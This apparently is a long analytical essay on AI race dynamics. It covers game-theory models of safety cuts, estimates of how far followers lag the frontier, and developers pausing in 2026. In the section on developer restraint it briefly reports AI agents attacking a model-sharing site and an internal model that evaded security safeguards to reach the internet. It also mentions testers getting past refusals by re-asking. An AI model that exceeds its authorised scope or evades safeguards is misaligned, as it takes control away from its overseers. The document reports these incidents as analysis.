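Selection works only if Birch outgrows Alder. But Alder's managers might drop gatekeeping before Birch has taken any of their customers, because they expect to lose. This *anticipatory cutting* can remove a costly method from an industry even if every firm survives and none has gained on another.

Developers can imitate a rival's safety cuts only after those cuts have succeeded, but they may cut safety earlier if they believe they would otherwise lose. Suppose Alder and Birch both test their models for four months, and each hears a false rumour that the other has stopped. Both then stop, which makes the rumours true. Their models come out four months earlier, and neither firm gains on the other. Untested systems can therefore predominate even if step 4 of the argument, that developers who avoid the cost gain influence, is false, as long as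 developers believe it. This also gives some reason for hope, because Alder might keep testing if it had good grounds to expect Birch to do so.

### A race with one move

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety teams would give up in a single race to build a transformative AI. In the model, each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

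The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with caution. At μ = 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only a tenth of the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams. At μ = 0.1, precautions matter far more than skill.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

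The calculation is simplest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen s, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

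s = μ / (en)

or, if that comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Each team in a crowded race is less likely to win anyway, so it loses less by making its AI more dangerous. Lower enmity has the opposite effect: at e = 0.5, the two teams take full precautions.

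No team gains from the risk it takes. They have all cut safety by the same amount, so each still wins with probability 1/n, as it would if they had all stayed careful. The odds formula for selection doesn't apply, because there are no careful teams for the others to outgrow.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

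| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If everyone's capability is known, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. At e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. A team that doesn't know whether the race is close has less reason to cut safety, since doing so might not change who wins.

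Adding developers increases the danger in most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues studied, but not all. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. In that case, at e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The model is very simplified. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't observe its rivals and respond. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster harms every team equally, whoever caused it.

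### Why quitting may not help

In an ordinary market, firms will cut safety only so far. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race to the bottom in which companies reduce safety spending until winning is barely worth it. A firm that expects a loss beyond that point can leave the business and make nothing instead.

A firm that leaves the race has no such protection from a catastrophe that harms everyone. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda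 explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes this reasoning to an extreme. Two states can each deploy an AI worth V to whoever deploys it first. Deployment costs I. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise both states suffer a loss of D. If the second state gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

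first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out of the comparison. Being first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 50%, V is 10, I is 1 and D is 20. The first state to deploy expects −6 and the other expects −10, so each hurries to be first, although both would get zero if neither deployed. If D doubles to 40, the payoffs fall to −16 and −20, and being first is still better by 4. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With D at 20, this range runs from 2 to 22, and a larger D widens it.

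A state that thinks its own AI is safer has an extra incentive to hurry. If it thinks its rival's system has only a 40% chance of being safe, its expected payoff from coming second is −12 instead of −10. This incentive grows with D, so the developers most worried about a catastrophe might race the hardest.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys. Suppose instead that waiting leaves an even chance that nobody deploys. With D at 20, the state that waits now expects −5, which is better than the −6 from deploying, and a larger D strengthens the case for waiting. The size of the catastrophe can therefore deter a developer only if the developer thinks its own restraint might prevent the catastrophe.

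This explains why other models of rivalry between states reach a more hopeful result. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which states decide whether to race before the race has begun. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that pausing is in a country's own interest above a certain level of catastrophic risk, which depends on how far ahead or behind the country is. Its model allows for catastrophes worse than losing to a geopolitical rival. Extinction is plausibly worse, but this is less obvious for smaller disasters.

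In Tan's model, competitors show restraint again if whoever deploys an unsafe system has to pay for the damage, or if the winner shares enough of the prize. If the second state gets half, there is nothing to gain by being first. Liability is a weaker deterrent against extinction, because nobody could collect damages afterward. Tan replies that a developer can't know beforehand whether a failure would be that severe, so the prospect of paying for a smaller disaster could still deter it.

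### When firms can hold back

Real developers make repeated decisions and can change course after seeing what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the capability that current safety research can handle, rises at a fixed speed g. If the leading firm goes above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Firms are *pacing* if they advance together at speed g and stay on the threshold.

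A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. Let λ be the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the true rate, which can rise as the firms pull away from safety. If the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, there are three possible outcomes:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing.
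- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't.

One of the paper's examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, shows where the two limits come from. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both pace, profits grow at half that rate, so joint restraint lowers each firm's growth rate by 0.5. But a firm that paces while its rival races gives up half of its own progress and gets nothing in return, which lowers its growth rate by 1. At a hazard of 0.9, avoiding disaster is worth the loss from joint restraint, but not the larger loss from pacing alone.

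The middle case is the clearest example of firms cutting safety because they expect their rivals to race. Both firms would rather pace, and each would if it expected the other to. But if each expects the other to race, racing is the best reply. The firms have a problem of trust, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Here, neither firm wants to cheat once it trusts the other. People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, but *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, disputes the comparison.

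Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research favours pacing, because firms then give up less speed to stay safe. This agrees with Christiano's view that coordination is easier when alignment requires less sacrifice. Even when the hazard is high, though, the leader races on if capabilities are already far above the threshold, since waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger.

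Pacing also depends on whether the firms can see each other's progress. If each firm learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, a cheater can build up a lead in secret. In the middle case, pacing then lasts only if the delay before deployment is short enough. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to find the opposite, that knowledge makes things worse, but its teams move only once and can use knowledge only to decide how much safety to cut. Firms that keep moving can use it to catch a cheater and retaliate.

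Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify another route to restraint, in which one firm convincingly commits to caution. According to UChicago Harris, that firm's competitors should then slow down too, which could leave them all better off. But a firm that could secretly speed up would have trouble convincing anyone of its commitment.

In these models, a developer can slow down despite competition, whereas the simpler claim is that competition forces everyone to cut safety. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI did slow down in 2026, when it paused parts of its frontier development. But most of the models assume that developers judge the danger correctly. A developer that underestimates the danger could race even when it is high enough that an accurate estimate would lead the developer to slow down.

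### Putting numbers on a takeoff

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of racing. The paper models three labs going through a takeoff, from the automation of machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the lab chooses the share for capability research. More capability research ends the takeoff sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make advanced systems safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three.

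A lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Gan compares three labs that choose their own research shares with the same labs bound by a common rule, which sets the one share that is best for them together.

| | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
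| Three labs, with speed no help in winning the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The gap between the first and last rows comes from what each lab counts when it considers another month of delay. Under the common rule, waiting costs the labs only the delay in receiving their money, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly risks, by at least that much.

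A lab acting alone needs a much larger benefit to justify a delay. Its delay makes only its own system safer, which accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, so it would require three times the reduction, or 0.75%. It doesn't count the protection it gives the other two labs, an effect economists call an *externality*. Waiting also lowers its chance of winning the prize, so it would require another 7.5%. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the figure under the common rule.

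The 7.5%, however, rests on assumptions rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and assumed that labs at full speed put half their computing into research. Gan then set the prize's sensitivity to speed so that three racing labs would choose exactly that share. The model therefore assumes an 18-month takeoff, rather than predicting one, and works out how strong the competition would have to be to produce it.

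The results depend heavily on that choice. If finishing early matters half as much, the racing labs take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. If it matters twice as much, they take just under 15 months and the chance rises to 81%. For a full-speed takeoff shorter than about 13 months, the labs don't settle on the assumed research share no matter how much finishing early matters. It still holds that if labs would really race this fast while facing so much danger, impatience and the uncounted hazard are not enough to explain it. A contest for the prize could explain the rest.

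The benefit of a common rule also depends on the assumed danger. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, which is still large but well below the 69 in the main case. The best common rule in the main case is also extreme, since it nearly stops capability research for years. It is easier to imagine governments adopting the version with at most 12 months of delay, but that version leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

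One lab can achieve some of this by itself. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three labs would achieve. If the lab cuts its research only to 5% or 10%, the figure is 28 to 30%. In this model, the lab's restraint therefore lowers the risk, though the lab gives up much of its chance of winning. But its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. With a smaller prize, some restraint by one lab would make the others speed up.

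In the model, racing could also undo part of the benefit of a safety method that everyone uses. If every lab has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs put all their remaining computing into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, it would fall to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits with no speed limit, will not slow the race.

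In this model, sharing every research finding immediately would end the race even without a speed limit. No lab could get ahead, so hurrying would not help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all three labs, so each lab would have to take into account all the danger it added. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Such sharing goes much further than releasing an open-weight model, which usually gives rivals a finished product after a delay and leaves the newest research private. It would also give the findings to foreign developers, who are not included in the model of the race.

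### An experiment with people

These results all concern hypothetical players who calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied real people, who played in pairs and chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step, while an Unsafe move advanced them by 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

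Only players who won or tied risked a setback at the end. The more often a player had chosen Unsafe, the higher the risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main statistical analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The researchers preregistered two hypotheses before collecting the data, and the data supported neither. Unsafe moves were common in every group, and people facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than people facing 60%. A separate test of how much risk each person liked to take did not predict their choices.

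The clearest other pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an Unsafe reply. People who began with an Unsafe move were also more likely to make Unsafe moves later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimates also imply that a lead no longer discouraged Unsafe moves if the player's own last move had been Unsafe. Players fall behind when their opponent plays Unsafe, and the researchers didn't assign positions at random, so it is hard to separate the effect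 of being behind from the effect of facing such an opponent.

Exploratory findings like these are more likely than preregistered ones to be flukes, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment. Everyone in the study played against a rival, so it can't show that competition made people less careful. It does offer some evidence that people in a race respond to each other's choices. That fits the idea that developers cut safety because they expect their rivals to, but participants were reacting to moves they had already seen, which is closer to retaliation or imitation.

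The risk in the experiment was also private, in that an Unsafe player endangered only their own winnings. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race between Safe and Unsafe players, treats risk the same way. In the models of catastrophe, one developer's carelessness can ruin everyone, including careful developers. If participants had shared the risk, they might have chosen Safe more often to spare each other, or less often because their own caution would no longer have protected them.

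## How many developers can reach the frontier, and how soon

Alder's managers have reason to fear Birch only if Birch can build a model about as good as theirs. Under step 2 of the argument, several developers can do this, but that claim covers three different abilities. Frontier developers can train such a model now, and followers can train one some months later. Modifiers download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards instead of training their own.

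### Counting them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, scores 150. In June 2026, the scores that Epoch AI gave to other models included these:

| Developer | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 |
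| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly tied at the top. Below them there is no obvious cutoff, because Google was about six points behind OpenAI and Alibaba about eight, and the margins of error are several points wide.

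Scores also don't show who *could* train a frontier model. xAI comes last in the table, but by Epoch AI's speculative estimates it used more than seven times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI did to train GPT-5. A company that can pay for training on that scale could probably reach the frontier with better methods. By that reasoning there are about five frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), all American.

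The four Chinese companies in the table are followers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ranked MiniMax's best model level with DeepSeek's in June and placed Xiaomi's MiMo a little lower. The Institute of Foundation Models, backed by the United Arab Emirates, is another candidate. David Bellamy, a researcher there, estimated in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that its model was about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. These three bring the number of followers to seven, and a looser standard would add more.

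Later in the year, Moonshot came closest to becoming a sixth frontier developer, but it looks more like a strong follower. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers then found that it was far behind those models at hacking.

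So roughly a dozen developers can train a model at the frontier or within a year of it. If each has an independent 10% chance of skipping a costly method, as before, the chance that at least one of the twelve skips it is 72%.

Nobody can count modifiers in the same way. One person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else, so even an accurate count would be a poor measure of how far the modified versions spread. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works after release, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals of hacking tasks without undoing this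 training, by asking again a few times.

Modifiers can't overtake the frontier by themselves because they depend on someone else to publish a better model. They can do harm without overtaking anyone, but the competition argument applies only if they also gain influence. They would most likely do that by charging less. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that for many routine tasks, cheaper models are good enough and can cost up to 50 times less. A hospital that pays for Alder's tested model might be tempted by that discount, even if the cheaper model isn't at the frontier.

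### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026, and Epoch AI found that the median time these models spent at the top was about seven weeks.

The seven-week figure measures how quickly leading models are overtaken. The leading company changes less often, because a new leading model often comes from the company that already led. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led for about seven months, from April 2025 until Google overtook it in November, although the leading model changed three times during that period. OpenAI regained the lead in December and still had it the following June.

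The lead can be tiny, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change at the top, however uncertain the increase is. In June 2026, OpenAI led Anthropic by 0.3 points. The two companies were practically tied, and either could have lost its place by delaying a release.

### How far behind the followers are

The *diffusion lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in followers' or openly released models. Epoch AI calculated this lag for open-weight models for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average.

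The method uses a lenient standard for catching up. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these re-estimates. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

Even six months may be too low an estimate of the gap. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference may arise because testers run open models through outside providers that degrade them. The leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, which hides part of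 their lead.

AISI measures a narrower ability, hacking, and in July 2026 put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before. The higher figure comes from longer simulated attacks. In one, a 32-step break-in at a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

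Most open-weight models that AISI tested in 2025 were further behind, by 6 to 10 months. The newer result covers only how quickly followers matched the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. AISI warned that this result doesn't show how soon followers will match the two much stronger hacking models that Anthropic and OpenAI produced in April 2026, and that it doesn't cover abilities other than hacking.

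Later measurements don't show that the lag kept shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind on hacking. The lag was about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. These tests differ from AISI's, so the higher numbers don't prove that the lag grew either. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, Lyptus Research compared models by how long humans take to do the hacking tasks the models can complete, and found a lag of about 5.7 months.

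The shortest recent estimate of how far open models trail closed ones is 3.4 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) bases it on when a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's score on Artificial Analysis's index. Most estimates for 2026 lie between 3 and 7 months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or not, had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

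### What shortens the lag and what lengthens it

Followers have much less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers are only months behind despite this handicap, which suggests that they get a lot of help from work the leaders have already done.

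Followers are helped partly by knowing that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several developers built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, although little about it was public. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would have to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the leader kept working.

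*Distillation* is a more direct kind of copying, in which a follower puts many questions to a leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, into smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI calls the available evidence patchy, but guesses from it that distillation lets a follower match a leader with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less.

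A distilled copy also loses some of the original's ability. R1 answered 71.5% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with a slightly smaller working size than R1 got 62.1%, one with about a fifth of R1's working size got 49.1%, and the smallest got 33.8%. Developers can hinder distillation by keeping their best models private, but they then give up the income from selling them, a cost similar to an alignment tax.

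Researchers also take ideas with them when they change employers. Towards AI's *GLM-5.2 Closes Most of the Open-Weight Gap in Ten Weeks* reports that Noam Shazeer joined OpenAI in June 2026. At Google, he had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Such moves spread knowledge among frontier developers but help followers less, because the richest companies pay the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for price differences between the countries.

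Theft could shorten the lag most abruptly. A thief who copied a leading developer's weights would have its model that day, without months of training, but would still need computers to run it and the knowledge to build the next one. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now runs its most sensitive work on restricted computers meant to be harder to steal from, and that by late 2026 it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Such security keeps dangerous weights out of other hands and also protects the lead that a slow alignment method uses up.

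The main obstacle for Chinese followers is a shortage of chips. The United States restricted exports of the most powerful ones in October 2022 (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*), and China's own chip industry is behind. Chinese companies can partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting computers abroad. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run. The leaders might also pull away if they can use far more copies of their own AI systems to speed up research.

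The lag for modifiers also depends on whether the best followers keep publishing their weights, which is a business decision. If they stopped, modifiers would fall further behind the frontier even if the followers were catching up. Meta, once the best-known American defender of open weights, released Muse Spark without publishing its weights, and Alibaba has also leaned towards closed releases. Other Chinese developers moved towards open releases after DeepSeek's success with R1.

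### How much delay a lead can pay for

Suppose Alder is L months ahead of a follower and spends D months on safety work during which its models don't improve. If the two otherwise advance at the same speed, Alder's lead afterwards is L − D months. It stays ahead only if

D < L

At the end of 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said when explaining the delay that leading American developers were a few months apart and that Chinese models were generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. The table compares a six-week delay (about 1.4 months) with the four months of testing in gatekeeping. A negative number means the developer has fallen behind.

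| Rival | Lead before (months) | After a six-week delay | After a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer, level | 0 | −1.4 | −4 |
| Frontier developer, three months behind | 3 | 1.6 | −1 |
| Open-weight follower, general ability (May 2026) | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Open-weight follower, hacking (October 2026, upper figure) | 7 | 5.6 | 3 |

A developer can thus delay by six weeks and stay ahead of open-weight followers on any of the recent estimates. It may well fall behind another frontier developer, though, unless that developer slows down too. Gatekeeping is harder to sustain because it uses up an entire four-month lead. For delays of a few weeks, then, the argument has to consider only the five or so frontier developers as rivals, but it has to include more of the followers as the delay gets longer.

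The lag L in this calculation could mean two things. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Nearly all published lags measure the first, but Alder needs the second. The two are equal only if both developers advance at the same steady speed.

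The time a developer needs to catch up can differ a lot from its published, backward-looking lag. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than the previous version, released ten weeks earlier, and 9 points lower than Claude Fable 5. At that pace it would have needed about eight weeks to reach Fable's score, but its backward-looking lag was 3.4 months. Progress comes in jumps, so one good release is a poor basis for a forecast. Still, a leader that relied on the published lag could be caught sooner than it expected.

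Delays also add up if each new model has to wait for safety work on the last one, so after k models the lead is L − kD. Five six-week delays would use up almost all of a seven-month lead. If Alder can instead train its next model while it tests the current one, each release is still late, but the delay doesn't grow. Whether a method's delay can overlap with other work may therefore matter more than its length.

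A leader loses less of its lead by delaying a release if its followers copy its models. A follower that trains on the answers of Alder's new model can't start until Alder releases that model, so Alder's delay also slows the follower. If half of the follower's progress depended on Alder's releases, a six-week delay would shorten Alder's lead by only about three weeks. The delay slows the follower much less if it can copy another frontier developer instead, as it usually can when several are nearly level.

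### The case of DeepSeek V3.2

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released V3.2 with open weights in December 2025. It scored 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below o3, which OpenAI had released in April. By that comparison, it was a little over seven months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2 with about a sixteenth of the computing power used for GPT-5.

DeepSeek's published document about the model didn't mention any safety testing before release. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim wrote that skipping such tests would have been extremely irresponsible, but that DeepSeek may have run them and kept the results private. He thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

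The release shows that a strong follower can publish its weights without publishing safety tests, which supports step 2 for followers. It doesn't show that DeepSeek left out alignment. AISI found that a later DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, sometimes refused hacking tasks, so somebody had trained that model, or a model it learned from, to refuse.

There is also no evidence that DeepSeek gained by the omission, which step 4 requires. Nobody outside the company knows how much time or money it saved, if any. V4-Pro came out in April 2026 with a score just below that of GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old. The scores are too uncertain to prove that DeepSeek had fallen further behind, but they don't show it catching up.

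The missing report could still affect other developers. Hashim wrote that it strengthens the argument for American companies to race and cut corners, since dangerous models might exist whatever they do. A rival that can't tell whether DeepSeek tested its model may cut its own testing, as with the false rumour about Alder and Birch. DeepSeek could have removed that reason to cut testing, without delaying the model, by publishing the results of any tests it did run.

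## Whether anything restrains developers who would skip safety

Step 3 of the argument is that nothing enforceable stops a developer from skipping a costly method. Several developers held back in 2026, but mostly by choice. *Self-restraint* lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. A *mutual promise* depends on rivals keeping their word, and nobody can punish a rival that breaks it. An *enforceable rule* carries a penalty that someone outside the company can impose.

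Strictly, only an enforceable rule can make step 3 false. The other restraints matter because the argument would also fail if every capable developer held back voluntarily, even without a law.

### Developers that restrain themselves

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge is good evidence that self-restraint gives way under competition. In 2023 the company pledged to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were not adequate for them. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

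Anthropic nevertheless held back that year without the pledge. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. The delay was as long as the testing in gatekeeping. If Amodei's estimate is right, a frontier developer has already accepted a setback of that size with no law requiring it.

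OpenAI's pauses were more abrupt. In August it announced a two-week halt to part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Both pauses followed incidents, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down as a precaution before anything had gone wrong. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had planned to release this model in October, but that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

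Anthropic's delay at the end of the year had no such trigger. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. His two main reasons, in the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

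One of the experiments is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. Researchers can carry on with the previous model in the meantime, so the wait costs less than 14 days of progress. If the new model would make research s times as fast, the delay is

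14 × (1 − 1/s) days

The rule delays development by about 2 days if the new model speeds up research by 20%, and by 7 days if it doubles the speed. The delay therefore grows as AI does more of the research, which is when a takeoff becomes a danger, but it can never exceed two weeks per model.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. Outsiders never saw the original date for pretraining, and the company decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work. The blog does believe there was some kind of delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The pause is also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic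 also released two new frontier models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks before the essay.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise can't show that investors liked the delay. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any loss of speed immediately lowers a company's share price.

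The 2026 pauses refute the claim that close competition makes restraint impossible. Anthropic and OpenAI were practically tied in June, so either company could easily have lost first place by delaying six weeks. But pausing may be something only leading companies can do. Both companies were several months ahead of the followers, and Anthropic's revised policy makes a pause depend on having a lead. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion on the stock market 11 days before the essay, while a poorer developer might need its next model to stay in business. The pauses are therefore little evidence of what a struggling follower would do.

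### Promises between rivals

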